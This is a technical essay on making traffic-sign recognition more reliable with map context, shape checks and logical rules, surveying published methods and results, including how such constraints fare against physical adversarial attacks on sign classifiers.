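*Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants* (Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, 2008) applies Bayes' rule to speed limit signs. The researchers worked at Siemens and the car-parts supplier VDO, and a US patent on the method, *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistant* (2014), lists Siemens as the owner. Their classifier has 29 labels: 14 speed limits from 5 to 130 km/h, 14 signs that end one of these limits, and a sign that ends all limits. The context consists of the street type, which has six possible values including "no information", and the map's speed limit, which has 16: the 14 limits, "no limit" and "no information".

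The method therefore needs a weight for each of 29 × 6 × 16 = 2,784 combinations. Bahlmann and colleagues considered estimating them from recorded signs but concluded that this would take hundreds of thousands of labelled road segments, which they didn't have. They derived the table from three rules instead. The first gives the range of limits on each type of street, and the second gives the limit that applies after an end sign:

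| Street type | Permitted limits (km/h) | After an end sign |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 60 and above, or no limit | no limit |
| Highway | 5 to 130 | 130 |
| Rural road | 5 to 100 | 100 |
| Urban road | 5 to 60 | 50 |
| Traffic-calming zone | 5 to 30 | 30 |

The third rule assumes that the true limit is never higher than the map's limit. A label that matches the map gets a weight of 1, any other permitted label gets 0.7, and all other labels get zero, so the method is a mask that gives slightly more weight to the map's label.

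Their example is an 80 sign on a motorway that the map also puts at 80. The digits were unusually far off-centre in the cropped image, and the classifier scored 60 at 0.50 and 80 at 0.45. The weights change these scores to

$$0.50 \times 0.7 = 0.35 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.45 \times 1 = 0.45$$

so the car correctly reports 80. With these weights, the map decides only close calls. Another permitted label still wins if its score is more than 1.43 times that of the label on the map, which for two labels means roughly 0.59 against 0.41.

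The same weights would have turned a correct 60 into an 80 if the sign had been a temporary 60 at roadworks and the classifier had produced the same two scores. Whether the method helps overall depends on how often each case occurs, which Bahlmann and colleagues didn't measure. Their published evidence is the single example above. They report that a ratio of 1 to 0.7 performed well in their tests but give no figures. They describe the tuning as "rather ad hoc" and leave a quantitative evaluation to future work.

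The zeros matter more than the choice of 0.7, because no image can overcome them. For motorways alone, the rules exclude 382 of the 464 combinations. Some of these exclusions are clearly useful. A 40 sign in a city can't become a 90, for instance. Others are hard to defend:

- No motorway sign can show less than 60. Bahlmann and colleagues base this on the minimum speed for German motorways, but roadworks can bring lower limits, and they themselves give construction zones as a reason for having a camera.
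- No sign can show more than the map. If the authorities raise a limit from 80 to 100, a car with the old map would exclude every new 100 sign. The rule assumes that a mapped limit differs from the true one only at construction sites, although the same paper warns that maps go out of date after a few years.
- If the map gives a motorway a limit of 50 or less, the first rule excludes everything below 60 and the third excludes everything above 50. All 29 labels then have a weight of zero, and renormalising means dividing by zero.

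With a simple mask, the last problem can occur only if the list is empty, because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero. It arises here because two rules that each seem reasonable contradict each other. A developer can find such contradictions before the car goes on sale by checking every context for an empty list.

A modern classifier would also need the correction for training frequencies. Bahlmann and colleagues didn't need it because their classifier models how well the image fits each label. They add that a classifier that outputs *p*(*y*|*x*) would also suit the method, because Bayes' rule connects the two quantities. This is true only if each label's score is first divided by that label's frequency in training.

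### When the car is unsure which road it is on

The camera reads a sign while the car is still on the previous stretch of road, but the relevant context is the stretch that begins at the sign. Bahlmann and colleagues suggest either waiting a few seconds until the car has entered that stretch or looking ahead on the map. Looking ahead is faster, but if the road forks before the next stretch, it is not yet clear which context applies. Errors in the satellite position also make the context uncertain.

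The solution is to average over the possible contexts. If *g* stands for the position data and *P*(*c*|*g*) for the probability of each context given that data, then

$$P(y|x,g) \propto p(x|y) \sum_{c} P(y|c)\,P(c|g)$$

Suppose a car in Germany has a 70% chance of being on an ordinary road and a 30% chance of being on the motorway beside it. On the motorway, 20% of the speed limit signs are 120s and none are 20s. On the ordinary road, 2% are 20s and none are 120s. The image fits 120 nine times as well as it fits 20, and fits nothing else. The two labels then score

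$$120:\; 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.054 \qquad\quad 20:\; 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.0014$$

and the car reports 120 with 97% confidence.

Two shortcuts give the wrong answer. If the software picks the more likely road, it excludes 120 and reports 20. If it renormalises the scores for each road and then averages the results, it gives 20 a probability of 70%, because only one of the two labels is valid on each road. Renormalising before averaging discards the image's evidence about the road. A clear 120 sign makes it much more likely that the car is near a motorway.

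Even a small doubt about the context weakens a hard constraint. If there is a 99% probability that the car is on the ordinary road, the label 20 gets a probability of 52% and 120 gets 48%. A cruder way to handle this doubt is to accept every label that is valid on any of the possible roads. This gives 120 a probability of 90%. It doesn't require estimates of how common each sign is, so it is safer when good counts aren't available.

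Both methods still need a sensible definition of the context. A driver on a service road can often see the motorway's signs, so the list for the service road should include them, even though their limits don't apply there.

### When the camera and the map make the same mistake

Multiplying the camera's evidence by the map's assumes that the two sources make errors independently. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes a case where they don't. A car has moved into an exit lane with a limit of 50. The camera reads an 80 sign to the left, which is meant for the main road, and the map also gives 80 because it still places the car on the main road. Any weighting of the two sources will produce 80, and their agreement increases the system's confidence in the wrong limit.

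Bargeton and colleagues added a camera-based lane-change detector as a third source of information, along with a few logical rules. Until the car changes lanes, the software ignores signs with a plate that restricts them to the exit. Once the car is in the exit lane, the software accepts only lower limits. On the test vehicle, this method gave the correct limit of 50 in the case above, but the researchers report only a handful of typical situations and no error rates.

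A later system from the same laboratory provides better evidence. Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai (2011), in *A complete system to determine the speed limit*, drove four routes in France, one of them twice, and measured the share of kilometres on which each method gave the right limit. They combined camera and map with Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to Bayes' rule that can assign part of the belief to "don't know". They tested the combination before and after adding software to read the plates under signs and keep track of lanes:

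| Route | Map alone | Camera alone (improved) | Combined, before | Combined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 48% | 67% | 86% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 69% | 45% | 60% | 74% |
| 4, sunny | 65% | 69% | 56% | 84% |
| 4, cloudy | 27% | 17% | not reported | 87% |

Puthon and colleagues improved the information about which lane a sign applied to, but kept the same theory for combining the two sources. Before the improvements, the combination did worse than the map alone on every route where they report both. Afterwards, it did better on all but one, where it matched the map. For a system like this, the lane information seems to matter more than the choice of formula.

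The cloudy run is hard to interpret. The combination was right on 87% of the distance, but the percentages for the two sources add up to only 44%, so choosing the better source each time can't fully explain the result. The system also remembers earlier limits, which might explain part of the difference. All these figures measure the limit that the car displays, including on long stretches without signs, so they don't show how often the map corrected a misread sign.

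Dempster-Shafer theory has its own version of renormalisation, which hides conflict in much the same way. Lauffenburger, Bradai and colleagues (2008), in *Navigation and Speed Signs Recognition Fusion for Enhanced Vehicle Location*, describe a highway where the camera correctly read 110 while the map, which wrongly treated the area as urban, gave 50. They calculated a conflict of 0.855 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard formula redistributes this conflict among the remaining possibilities, and the system reported 110 with a belief of 0.72. They note that the conflict fell to 0.30 after the combination. But the map still gave 50, and a car that keeps only the figures from after the combination loses the best evidence that its map is wrong.

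### Masking a trained classifier or training a new one

A developer can also train a smaller classifier that has only the valid labels, as NVIDIA does for its three regions, instead of masking a large one. In theory, both methods give the same result. A perfect classifier trained only on images of signs in *V(c)* would learn the probability of each label given that the sign is in *V(c)*, which is *p*(*y*|*x*) / *m*(*x*,*c*). Any difference between the methods comes from limited data and imperfect training.

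These imperfections could favour either method. A network that has to distinguish only the seven Irish speed limits can use all its capacity for them, but it is trained on fewer images, and pictures of foreign signs might have helped it learn digits.

Sipka and colleagues made the closest available comparison, although they changed how common the labels were and didn't remove any. They trained a network on images with one set of label frequencies. To adapt to a test set with different frequencies, they either reweighted the network's output or trained a new network on images sampled to match the test. On CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, reweighting a network trained on balanced data gave 69.1% accuracy and retraining gave 67.3%. The gap was wider for networks trained on uneven data. Reweighting gave 33.0% and retraining 25.0% on Places365, and on the large image collection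 ImageNet they gave 37.3% and 30.0%. The original ImageNet network scored 34.3% with no adjustment, which was also better than retraining. The researchers trained each new network only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but reweighting was more accurate in every comparison that used their preferred estimate of the training frequencies.

Another option is to keep all the labels but apply the rules during training as well as afterwards. Ledaguenel and colleagues compared this with masking alone on handwritten digits and two sets of photographs. Both methods clearly beat a network without rules. Training with the rules gave better results early on, but the difference shrank as training continued and was smaller for larger networks. The benefit of using rules at all also shrank with network size, though it didn't disappear. The rules in these tests described how labels fit together, such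 as that every crocodile is a reptile, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about road signs.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares training a specialised network together with symbolic rules against prompting a general-purpose model and applying the rules to its answers. Across five benchmarks, the advantage of training narrowed as the general-purpose models grew, although it remained large on some benchmarks. A sign classifier in a car is much smaller than these models, so training it with the rules might still help.

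The practical argument for masking is stronger than the argument from these accuracy figures. With 27 countries and three road types, a manufacturer would need up to 81 separate classifiers, and would have to retrain and retest at least one of them whenever a rule changed. With a mask, it can correct a line in a table without retraining the network. A mask also preserves the valid mass, which a classifier without the excluded labels can't calculate. Separate training makes most sense for large regions with distinctive signs and plenty of images. Within a region, masking or reweighting is the better default.

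## Checking a label against the sign's shape, colour and surroundings

If a classifier reads a stop sign on a city street as "speed limit 45", the location doesn't rule out that label, because both signs are valid there. The sign's shape does rule it out, because stop signs in Germany and the United States are octagonal and speed limit signs never are. Software that determines the shape separately from the label can detect that the two predictions contradict each other.

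A known shape shortens the valid list. If *s* is the shape, the labels that remain are

$$V(c,s) = \{\,y \in V(c) : \text{sign } y \text{ has shape } s \text{ in context } c\,\}$$

Checking a label against the sign's shape and colour rules out everything but "stop" for an octagon, but it leaves every speed limit possible for a red-edged circle in Germany. The check doesn't help when a car reads an American 35 sign as 85, since both are white rectangles. Stallkamp and colleagues found that classifiers tend to confuse German signs of the same shape, so a shape check should catch few everyday errors. It is more promising against attacks, because the attacker may aim for the label of a sign with a different shape. Its main drawback is that the shape and the label are predicted from the same camera image, so whatever causes an error in one can also cause an error in the other.

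### Two rules in one sentence

Developers use the link between stop signs and octagons in two rules. "Octagon ⇒ stop" requires the label "stop" whenever the software detects an octagon, while "stop ⇒ octagon" rules out that label when there is no octagon.

| Octagon seen? | Label is "stop"? | Octagon ⇒ stop | Stop ⇒ octagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | holds | holds |
| yes | no | broken | holds |
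| no | yes | holds | broken |
| no | no | holds | holds |

The rule that every octagonal sign is a stop sign is true only while no other sign on the list is octagonal. The reverse rule, that every stop sign is octagonal, is false in Japan, where the stop sign is an upside-down triangle. For most signs, only the second kind of rule is true. A German 50 sign has to be circular, for example, but other signs are circular too.

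### Combining a classifier with shape detectors

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system called KEMLP that uses rules in both directions, from label to feature and from feature to label. The main model, an ordinary sign classifier, predicts a label. Auxiliary models check for individual features, such as an octagonal border. A factor graph, a set of variables linked by weighted rules, then combines all these predictions into a probability for each possible output.

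The simplest case has only two outputs, *o* = 1 for "stop" and *o* = 0 for "not stop". Let *s*<sub>\*</sub> be the main model's answer. Each *s*ᵢ is the answer of a "permissive" detector, which supports a rule of the form *s*ᵢ ⇒ *o*, and each *s*ⱼ is the answer of a "preventative" detector, which supports a rule of the form *o* ⇒ *s*ⱼ. The probability of an output is

$$P(o \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

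𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and *b*ₒ is an adjustment for each output. Every rule has a finite weight, so this is a soft constraint.

Suppose that stickers on a stop sign make the main model answer "not stop", while both octagon detectors still see an octagon. With invented weights of 2 for the main model and 3 for each rule, and no adjustment, the totals are:

| Term | Total for "stop" | Total for "not stop" |
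|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the main model | 0 | 2 |
| Octagon ⇒ stop | 3 | 0 |
| Stop ⇒ octagon | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 |

The probability of "stop" is *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + *e*⁵), or 73%, so the system corrects the error. The rule "stop ⇒ octagon" adds 3 to both columns, so it has no effect here. It matters for the opposite error, when the main model labels a round sign "stop" and neither detector finds an octagon. "Stop" then scores 5 and "not stop" scores 6, which is higher only because of this rule.

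The result depends heavily on the weights. If the main model had a weight of 4, the wrong label would win by 7 to 6. KEMLP learns its weights by choosing those that make the correct outputs in the training data most probable. But the main model is almost always right on ordinary images, so it would get a dominant weight and the rules would have almost no influence. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped the main model's answer at random in a chosen share of the training examples, which made the system give the detectors some weight. This share is an assumption about how common attacks are.

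### What the shape detectors gained and lost

Gürel and colleagues used 12 types of sign from the German benchmark, with 14,880 images for training and 3,888 for testing. They wrote 24 rules, one permissive and one preventative for each type. To check the border, the software separates the sign from its background with an older image-processing method called GrabCut, then keeps only the border and passes it to a small neural network. To check the content, it traces the outlines of the digits or arrows. The complete system has 19 models, 18 of them auxiliary.

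Some rules that held for the experiment's 12 signs are false on the road. Six of the signs had a border that no other sign in the set shared, so the border alone identified them. One was the construction sign. On German roads, many other danger signs have the same red-edged triangle, so a system with the rule "triangle ⇒ construction" would report roadworks at each of them. A developer with a full list of signs would have to drop this rule or combine the border with the symbol inside it.

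The table shows the accuracy of the standard main model, alone and as part of KEMLP. In the pixel attacks, the attacker may change each colour value (0 to 255) by up to the amount shown.

| Test | Main model alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs with stickers | 5% | 87.5% |
| All 12 signs, unaltered | 99.38% | 98.28% |
| Pixel changes up to 4 | 67.31% | 85.39% |
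| Pixel changes up to 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| Pixel changes up to 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% |

In the sticker test, the number of stop signs read correctly rose from 2 to 35 out of 40. The result is impressive, but the sample is small, and the researchers placed the stickers digitally instead of photographing real ones.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered signs raised the number of errors among the 3,888 test images from about 24 to about 67. Against pixel changes of up to 8, KEMLP gains 28.63 percentage points on attacked signs and loses 1.10 on unaltered ones, so it reduces total errors only if attackers have altered more than about 3.7% of the signs a car meets, or one in 27. The real share is surely far lower, so KEMLP would make slightly more errors on a typical drive. It could still be worth using, because an attack can be much more dangerous than an ordinary misreading.

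Gürel and colleagues also chose the share of flipped answers separately for each type of test and reported the best result. The share was 40% for the stickers and 80% for the pixel attacks shown here, but a car would need one setting for everything. They also tested a fixed share of 50% against 46 kinds of attack and image damage, and report that KEMLP still did consistently better than the main model.

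Training a network on images with small rectangular patches offers some of the same protection without any rules. A network that the researchers trained this way read 90% of the stickered stop signs correctly, slightly more than KEMLP did with the standard network, although its accuracy on unaltered stop signs was 95%. The two defences seem to complement each other, since KEMLP reached 100% on both sets of signs when it used this network as its main model.

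### Whether the detectors fail independently

The theory behind KEMLP assumes that, once the true sign and the presence or absence of an attack are fixed, the models make their errors independently. In the simplest version, the main model is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are *n* detectors of each kind. Each detector has a chance *α* of giving the correct answer when its rule is relevant and a chance *ε* of raising a false alarm. Gürel and colleagues prove that the accuracy is then at least

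$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha - \epsilon)^2}$$

With ten fairly weak detectors of each kind (*α* = 0.8, *ε* = 0.3), the formula guarantees 99.3%. But each sign in the experiment had only one rule of each kind, and for *n* = 1 the formula guarantees at most 86%, even with perfect detectors.

The independence assumption is also hard to accept for the stop sign. Both of its detectors use the same border, cut out of the same image by the same software, and they have the same network design. If snow covers a corner of the sign or GrabCut cuts in the wrong place, both are likely to fail. Measuring the shape with another sensor, such as a laser scanner, would help more than adding detectors of the same border, which would add little.

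The attacks were a weak test of this assumption. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the network's internal workings to calculate the most damaging changes to an image. Gürel and colleagues aimed these attacks at the main model alone, because parts of the complete system, such as GrabCut, don't allow the usual calculation. The octagon detectors therefore received images designed to fool a different network. This also weakens the comparison with specially trained networks, which were attacked directly.

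In a harder test, the researchers trained a copy of the whole system on its outputs and designed attacks against the copy. When pixel values changed by up to 8, KEMLP labelled 76.18% of the images correctly, compared with 60.52% for the main model. This is better evidence of a real benefit, although attacking a copy usually does less damage than attacking the original.

### Using the rest of the street scene

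The surroundings can also show whether an object is a traffic sign at all. In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (2021), Adilova, Schulz and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS and Volkswagen wrote rules that help tell pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic signals apart. The rules use probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. If A and B have truth values *a* and *b*, then "A and B" has the value max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). A rule is fully satisfied if its conclusion is at least as true as its condition.

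One of their rules is that an object with red and white in it is a traffic sign. If "has red" is 0.9 and "has white" is 0.8, the condition has the value 0.7. If the system gives "is a traffic sign" the value 0.4, the conclusion falls short by 0.3. The penalty is the rule's weight times the square of this shortfall, and the software looks for the values that minimise the total penalty.

Adilova and colleagues learned the rules' weights from annotated driving images, which also tested the intuitions behind the rules. The red-and-white rule received a weight of only 0.181. The rule that an object with no white, blue, yellow or red is not a traffic sign received 0.709. The rule that an object near a traffic sign is probably a pedestrian received almost zero, so the data didn't support it.

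They then added artificial fog, frost, snow and brightness to the test images. The neural network's accuracy fell sharply, while the scores from the rules barely changed. This is little evidence of how well the rules would work in real fog, because the software took the outline of every object from the human annotations, which the fog didn't affect. A car would first have to find the object in the foggy image. Some of the apparent robustness is also trivial, because snow and brightness add white to the picture, which raised the scores from the rules for traffic signs. The test included only about 20 pedestrians, compared with about 2,000 traffic signs.

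Even with perfect outlines, these rules couldn't distinguish a 50 sign from an 80 sign. They might help with errors like the one in Edge-TSR, which labelled a decorative roadside board "direction", but only if the board looks different from a sign or stands in an unusual place.

### Learning the rules from a few images

Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad of the University of Surrey used inductive logic programming to avoid writing rules by hand in *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection* (2023). This method takes a few positive and negative examples, with facts about each, and searches for a rule that covers only the positive ones. Standard image software supplied the facts, such as "has the shape octagon", "has the colour red" or "has a word close to *stop*".

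One of the two learning programs needed only two images, a stop sign and some other sign, to learn the rule that a stop sign carries a word closely matching "stop". The rule correctly identified all the stop signs in the test, including ones with stickers or painted stains. A conventional network trained on about 35,000 German images correctly labelled 83.3% of the stained signs but none of the stickered ones.

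The learned rule doesn't include the octagonal shape or the colour red, because the word "stop" alone separated the examples. It would miss a stop sign in another language, and it could accept a bus stop sign. The software also counts "top" as a close match, so a shop sign might qualify. Negative examples like these would have forced the program to find a better rule, but the basic collection had only ten stop signs, ten signs with a limit of 45 and ten others.

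The attacks were also easy for this method to handle because they were designed to fool image classifiers and left the word legible. For speed limits, the program learned that a 45 sign is one with the digits 4 and 5. That rule relies on the digits, and McAfee's tape changed one of them.

In *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad used learned rules to train a neural network. The network predicts a sign, a shape and a colour for every image, and each of the 11 signs has a rule such as "a no-passing sign is a red circle". If the network gives "no passing" a probability of 0.8, "red" 0.9 and "circle" 0.7, one version of the method multiplies these numbers to get a degree of satisfaction of about 0.5 for the rule. Another version, named after the logician Gödel, takes the smallest number, 0.7. The software subtracts the highest degree of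 satisfaction among the rules from 1 and adds the result to the training penalty. If the no-passing rule has the highest degree, the first version adds about 0.5 and the second adds 0.3.

Over ten training runs with 1,650 images, both versions classified attacked stop signs more accurately on average than the same network without rules, and the Gödel version was the most accurate. The paper shows the gains only in charts.

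This penalty encourages predictions that are consistent with each other, but not necessarily correct. If the network confidently labels a stop sign "no passing", "red" and "circle", it satisfies a rule almost perfectly. The ordinary training penalty discourages the wrong label, but only on images whose true label is known. On the road, a single network predicts both the shape and the sign, so an attack that changes one prediction may well change the other to match. Separate detectors like KEMLP's are a better safeguard against this.

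### How often detectors contradict themselves

The experiments with signs used a few dozen rules at most. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested 243 logical rules on videos of street scenes. The task is to find each road user or traffic light and choose from 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green for the same traffic light at the same time. Others are more like "stop ⇒ octagon", such as the rule that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Only about five million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels satisfy every rule.

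To avoid ruling out correct labels, Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules that people sometimes break, such as "pedestrians cross at crossings", and kept only requirements that held for every annotated object in the videos. They dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some annotations mistakenly marked objects as doing both. A developer of sign rules could also test each rule against recorded drives, although these may lack rare signs.

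Six detectors that were among the best at the time broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes reported a traffic light that was both red and green. Other violations were less blatant. Two of the requirements are that certain labels must be present, for example that every object must be labelled as something. A detector also breaks these if it gives no label a high enough score, which probably explains why the rate rose to 99% when the researchers counted only labels with very high scores.

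They tried using the requirements in training, where broken rules add to the penalty, and after the network, where a solver replaces each invalid combination with a valid one. The results for the best detector, measured by mean average precision, were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No rules | 30.78 |
| Correct as few labels as possible | 30.56 |
| Correct the least reliable labels | 30.78 |
| Rules in training only | 31.78 |
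| Rules in training, then correct the least reliable labels | 31.81 |

Correcting as few labels as possible lowered the score of all six detectors. If a detector gives "red" 0.9 and "green" 0.6, removing either label counts as one change, so the solver may remove the more likely one. The better method, which never lowered the score, penalises changes to labels that the detector usually gets right and is confident about. Sign recognition software also needs some measure of which prediction is more reliable when a label and a shape conflict.

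Nearly all of the improvement came from training with the rules, but training did not significantly reduce the number of violations. Only the solver guaranteed valid output, and it had almost no effect on this detector's accuracy. The gain of about one point is uncertain, because it comes from the best of several settings, and one way of turning the rules into a penalty lowered the score to 29.57. The solver took about a thousandth of a second at most.

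Rules seem to help more when there are few labelled images to learn from. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites improvements of up to 3.95% in mean average precision when only 20% of the data had labels. *ROAD-R*'s successor, *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), applied the approach to a larger driving dataset, where the biggest gains were in locating road users.

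### Newer ways to enforce the rules

Since 2025, researchers have focused on guaranteeing that a network's output obeys its rules. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compares two established methods. The first, a semantic loss, encourages valid combinations during training. The second, a semantic probabilistic layer, builds the rules into the network's final stage as hard constraints.

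Suppose a network gives "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.60 and "stop" 0.40, and gives "octagon" 0.95 and "rectangle" 0.05. In the simplest case, a layer that compares whole combinations multiplies these numbers:

$$\text{stop, octagon: } 0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.38 \qquad \text{speed limit 45, rectangle: } 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.03$$

It excludes the other two combinations and reports a stop sign with 93% probability. The clear octagon outweighs the doubtful label.

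Comparing every combination becomes too slow for large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a faster layer that decides one variable at a time, picking the highest-scoring value that the rules and the earlier decisions still allow. On the task of finding a path across a 30 × 30 grid, all of its paths were valid, compared with less than 7% for approximate methods, while the exact methods ran out of time.

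When choosing a single label from a list of valid ones, CASPER makes the same choice as a mask but changes the scores less. In an example from Konathala and colleagues, three options have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the rules allow only the first. A mask would raise the first option to 1, whereas CASPER outputs 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. This puts the valid option just ahead, and the close scores still show that the original prediction conflicted with the rules.

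With several variables, the developer chooses the order in which the layer decides them, and that order can change the result. In the stop sign example, deciding the shape first gives "octagon" and therefore "stop". Deciding the label first gives "speed limit 45", and the layer must then change the correct octagon into a rectangle. Both results obey the rules, though the second is wrong. A sign has so few possible shapes and colours that software can compare all the combinations instead, so a developer has little reason to risk this error in a car.

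*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) enforces the rules during training. It limits the values that can reach the network's last stage, searches for any permitted values that would break a rule, and adjusts that stage until the search finds none. The finished network then needs no correction while it runs. Guaranteeing the rules this way gave slightly lower accuracy than correcting the training data and the output. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026), which handles rules that change with the input, also reports a trade-off between tighter rules and accuracy.

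Correcting the output afterwards remains competitive. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks with rules of varying difficulty, and an exact solver applied after the network did better than layers that make approximate corrections inside it. On the tasks with yes-or-no labels, however, the most accurate model was not given the rules. It predicted the labels one after another, learned from the data how they fit together and almost never broke a rule. The data in these tasks always obeyed the rules, which favours a model that learns from examples. Buleshnyi and colleagues also describe the requirements in ROAD-R as very simple, and "a stop sign is an octagon" is no more complicated. A good modern network may learn such rules from ordinary images, and an explicit check would then catch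 fewer errors.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the most direct recent successor for traffic signs, uses descriptions instead of logical rules. In its training method, LAMDA, a model that understands both images and text describes what each sign looks like, and training moves the classifier's internal representation of an image towards the description of the correct sign. Of the ten methods compared, only LAMDA improved robustness against every attack on every network and dataset. It also raised accuracy on unaltered signs in seven of eight settings, whereas KEMLP lowered it with the standard network. LAMDA adds no computation while the car is driving, but it doesn't produce a separate shape prediction that the car could check the label against.

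## What the constraint does against deliberate tampering

A hard constraint limits which wrong labels an attacker can produce by tampering with a sign. Suppose the attacker targets a 30 km/h sign in a German town, and the valid list for urban roads runs from 5 to 60, as in the rules that Bahlmann and colleagues wrote. The list reduces the wrong limits the attacker can aim for from 13, the highest being 130, to six, the highest being 60. As long as the car has the right context, no sticker, paint or projected light can make it report 130.

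An attacker can still do harm with the labels that remain. If the car reads a 30 km/h sign as 50, the driver probably won't question it, because 50 is the usual limit in German towns. A car has 2.8 times as much kinetic energy at 50 km/h as at 30. An attacker who wants the car to brake could aim for a reading of 5 km/h, which is also a valid label.

The mask protects against tampering only by removing labels that are invalid in context. It doesn't make the remaining labels any harder for an attacker to reach, and it may make them slightly easier. For example, if a speed limit of 50 is valid, the attacker only has to make 50 outscore the other valid labels instead of every other label.

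The remaining labels also tend to be the ones an attacker can most easily make the classifier output. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with infrared light, which people can't see but many car cameras can. In simulations, the attacks made a classifier for German signs read other speed limits as 120 in up to 99.9% of cases and as 20 in up to 96.1%. They made it read a stop sign as a speed limit in at most 76.4%, probably because the signs look so different. On an ordinary German road, the catalogue's motorway rule would exclude the 120 but not the 20.

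In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers put an infrared display in front of a real 30 km/h sign. The classifiers' wrong labels included 70, "no vehicles", "no passing" and the end of all limits. The urban list above would exclude 70 but would have to allow "no vehicles" and "no passing", since towns have both signs.

How much a rule helps also depends on whether the attacker plans for it. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studied this with data on network traffic and phishing, where rules link the features of each input. For example, certain flags can occur only in one type of connection. Up to 82% of the inputs that standard attack methods produced broke such rules, and enforcing the rules raised accuracy by up to 34%. The researchers then designed an attack that obeys the rules, but producing working examples this way was far harder.

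Sign recognition would benefit less, because Sheatsley's attacker has to satisfy many rules at once, while an attacker facing a list of valid labels only has to pick a number on it. An *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence, therefore takes almost no extra effort. The list isn't secret either, because it follows from published traffic law.

### How far the image has to change

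A constraint can also make it harder to cause any error at all. The *certified radius*, *R*, measures this as a distance from the original image within which no change can alter the reported label. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where a change from black to white counts as 1.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a way to calculate such a radius for any classifier. The software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the system reports the label with the most votes. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is the winner's share of the votes and *p*<sub>B</sub> the runner-up's, then

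$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Because the software makes a finite number of copies, it cautiously uses a low estimate for *p*<sub>A</sub> and a high one for *p*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that a 35 mph sign on a city street gets 70% of the votes for 35, 25% for 85, 4% for 45 and 1% for 25. The runner-up is 85. If the rules exclude 85, the runner-up becomes 45, and the radius nearly doubles:

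$$\text{without the list: } R = 0.25 \times (0.524 + 0.674) = 0.30$$

$$\text{with the list: } R = 0.25 \times (0.524 + 1.751) = 0.57$$

The radius grows only if the excluded label was the runner-up. If 45 had received 25% of the votes and 85 only 4%, excluding 85 would have left the radius at 0.30.

Many calculations replace *p*<sub>B</sub> with 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>, which is simpler but gives a smaller radius, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. This shortcut would hide the gain here, because it gives a radius of 0.26 with or without the list. A developer who wants to measure the effect of a constraint should estimate *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> separately, as *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) does.

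### Why the votes must stay as they are

Renormalising the votes after excluding 85, so that the valid labels add up to 100% again, gives the wrong radius. It raises the share for 35 to 93% and the share for 45 to 5.3%, and the formula then gives 0.78.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance *d* changes Φ⁻¹ of any label's share by at most *d*/σ. The gap between these values for 35 and 45 therefore shrinks by at most 2*d*/σ, so 45 can't overtake 35 before *d* reaches *R*. The bound holds for each label separately, so the system can ignore the votes for 85 without affecting the proof. The same bound doesn't apply to a renormalised share, because that share also depends on the valid mass, which changes with the image too.

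Cohen and colleagues also prove that their formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier. For any change larger than *R*, some classifier would produce the same votes on the original image but give a different answer on the changed one. A guarantee of 0.78 would therefore be false for some classifiers.

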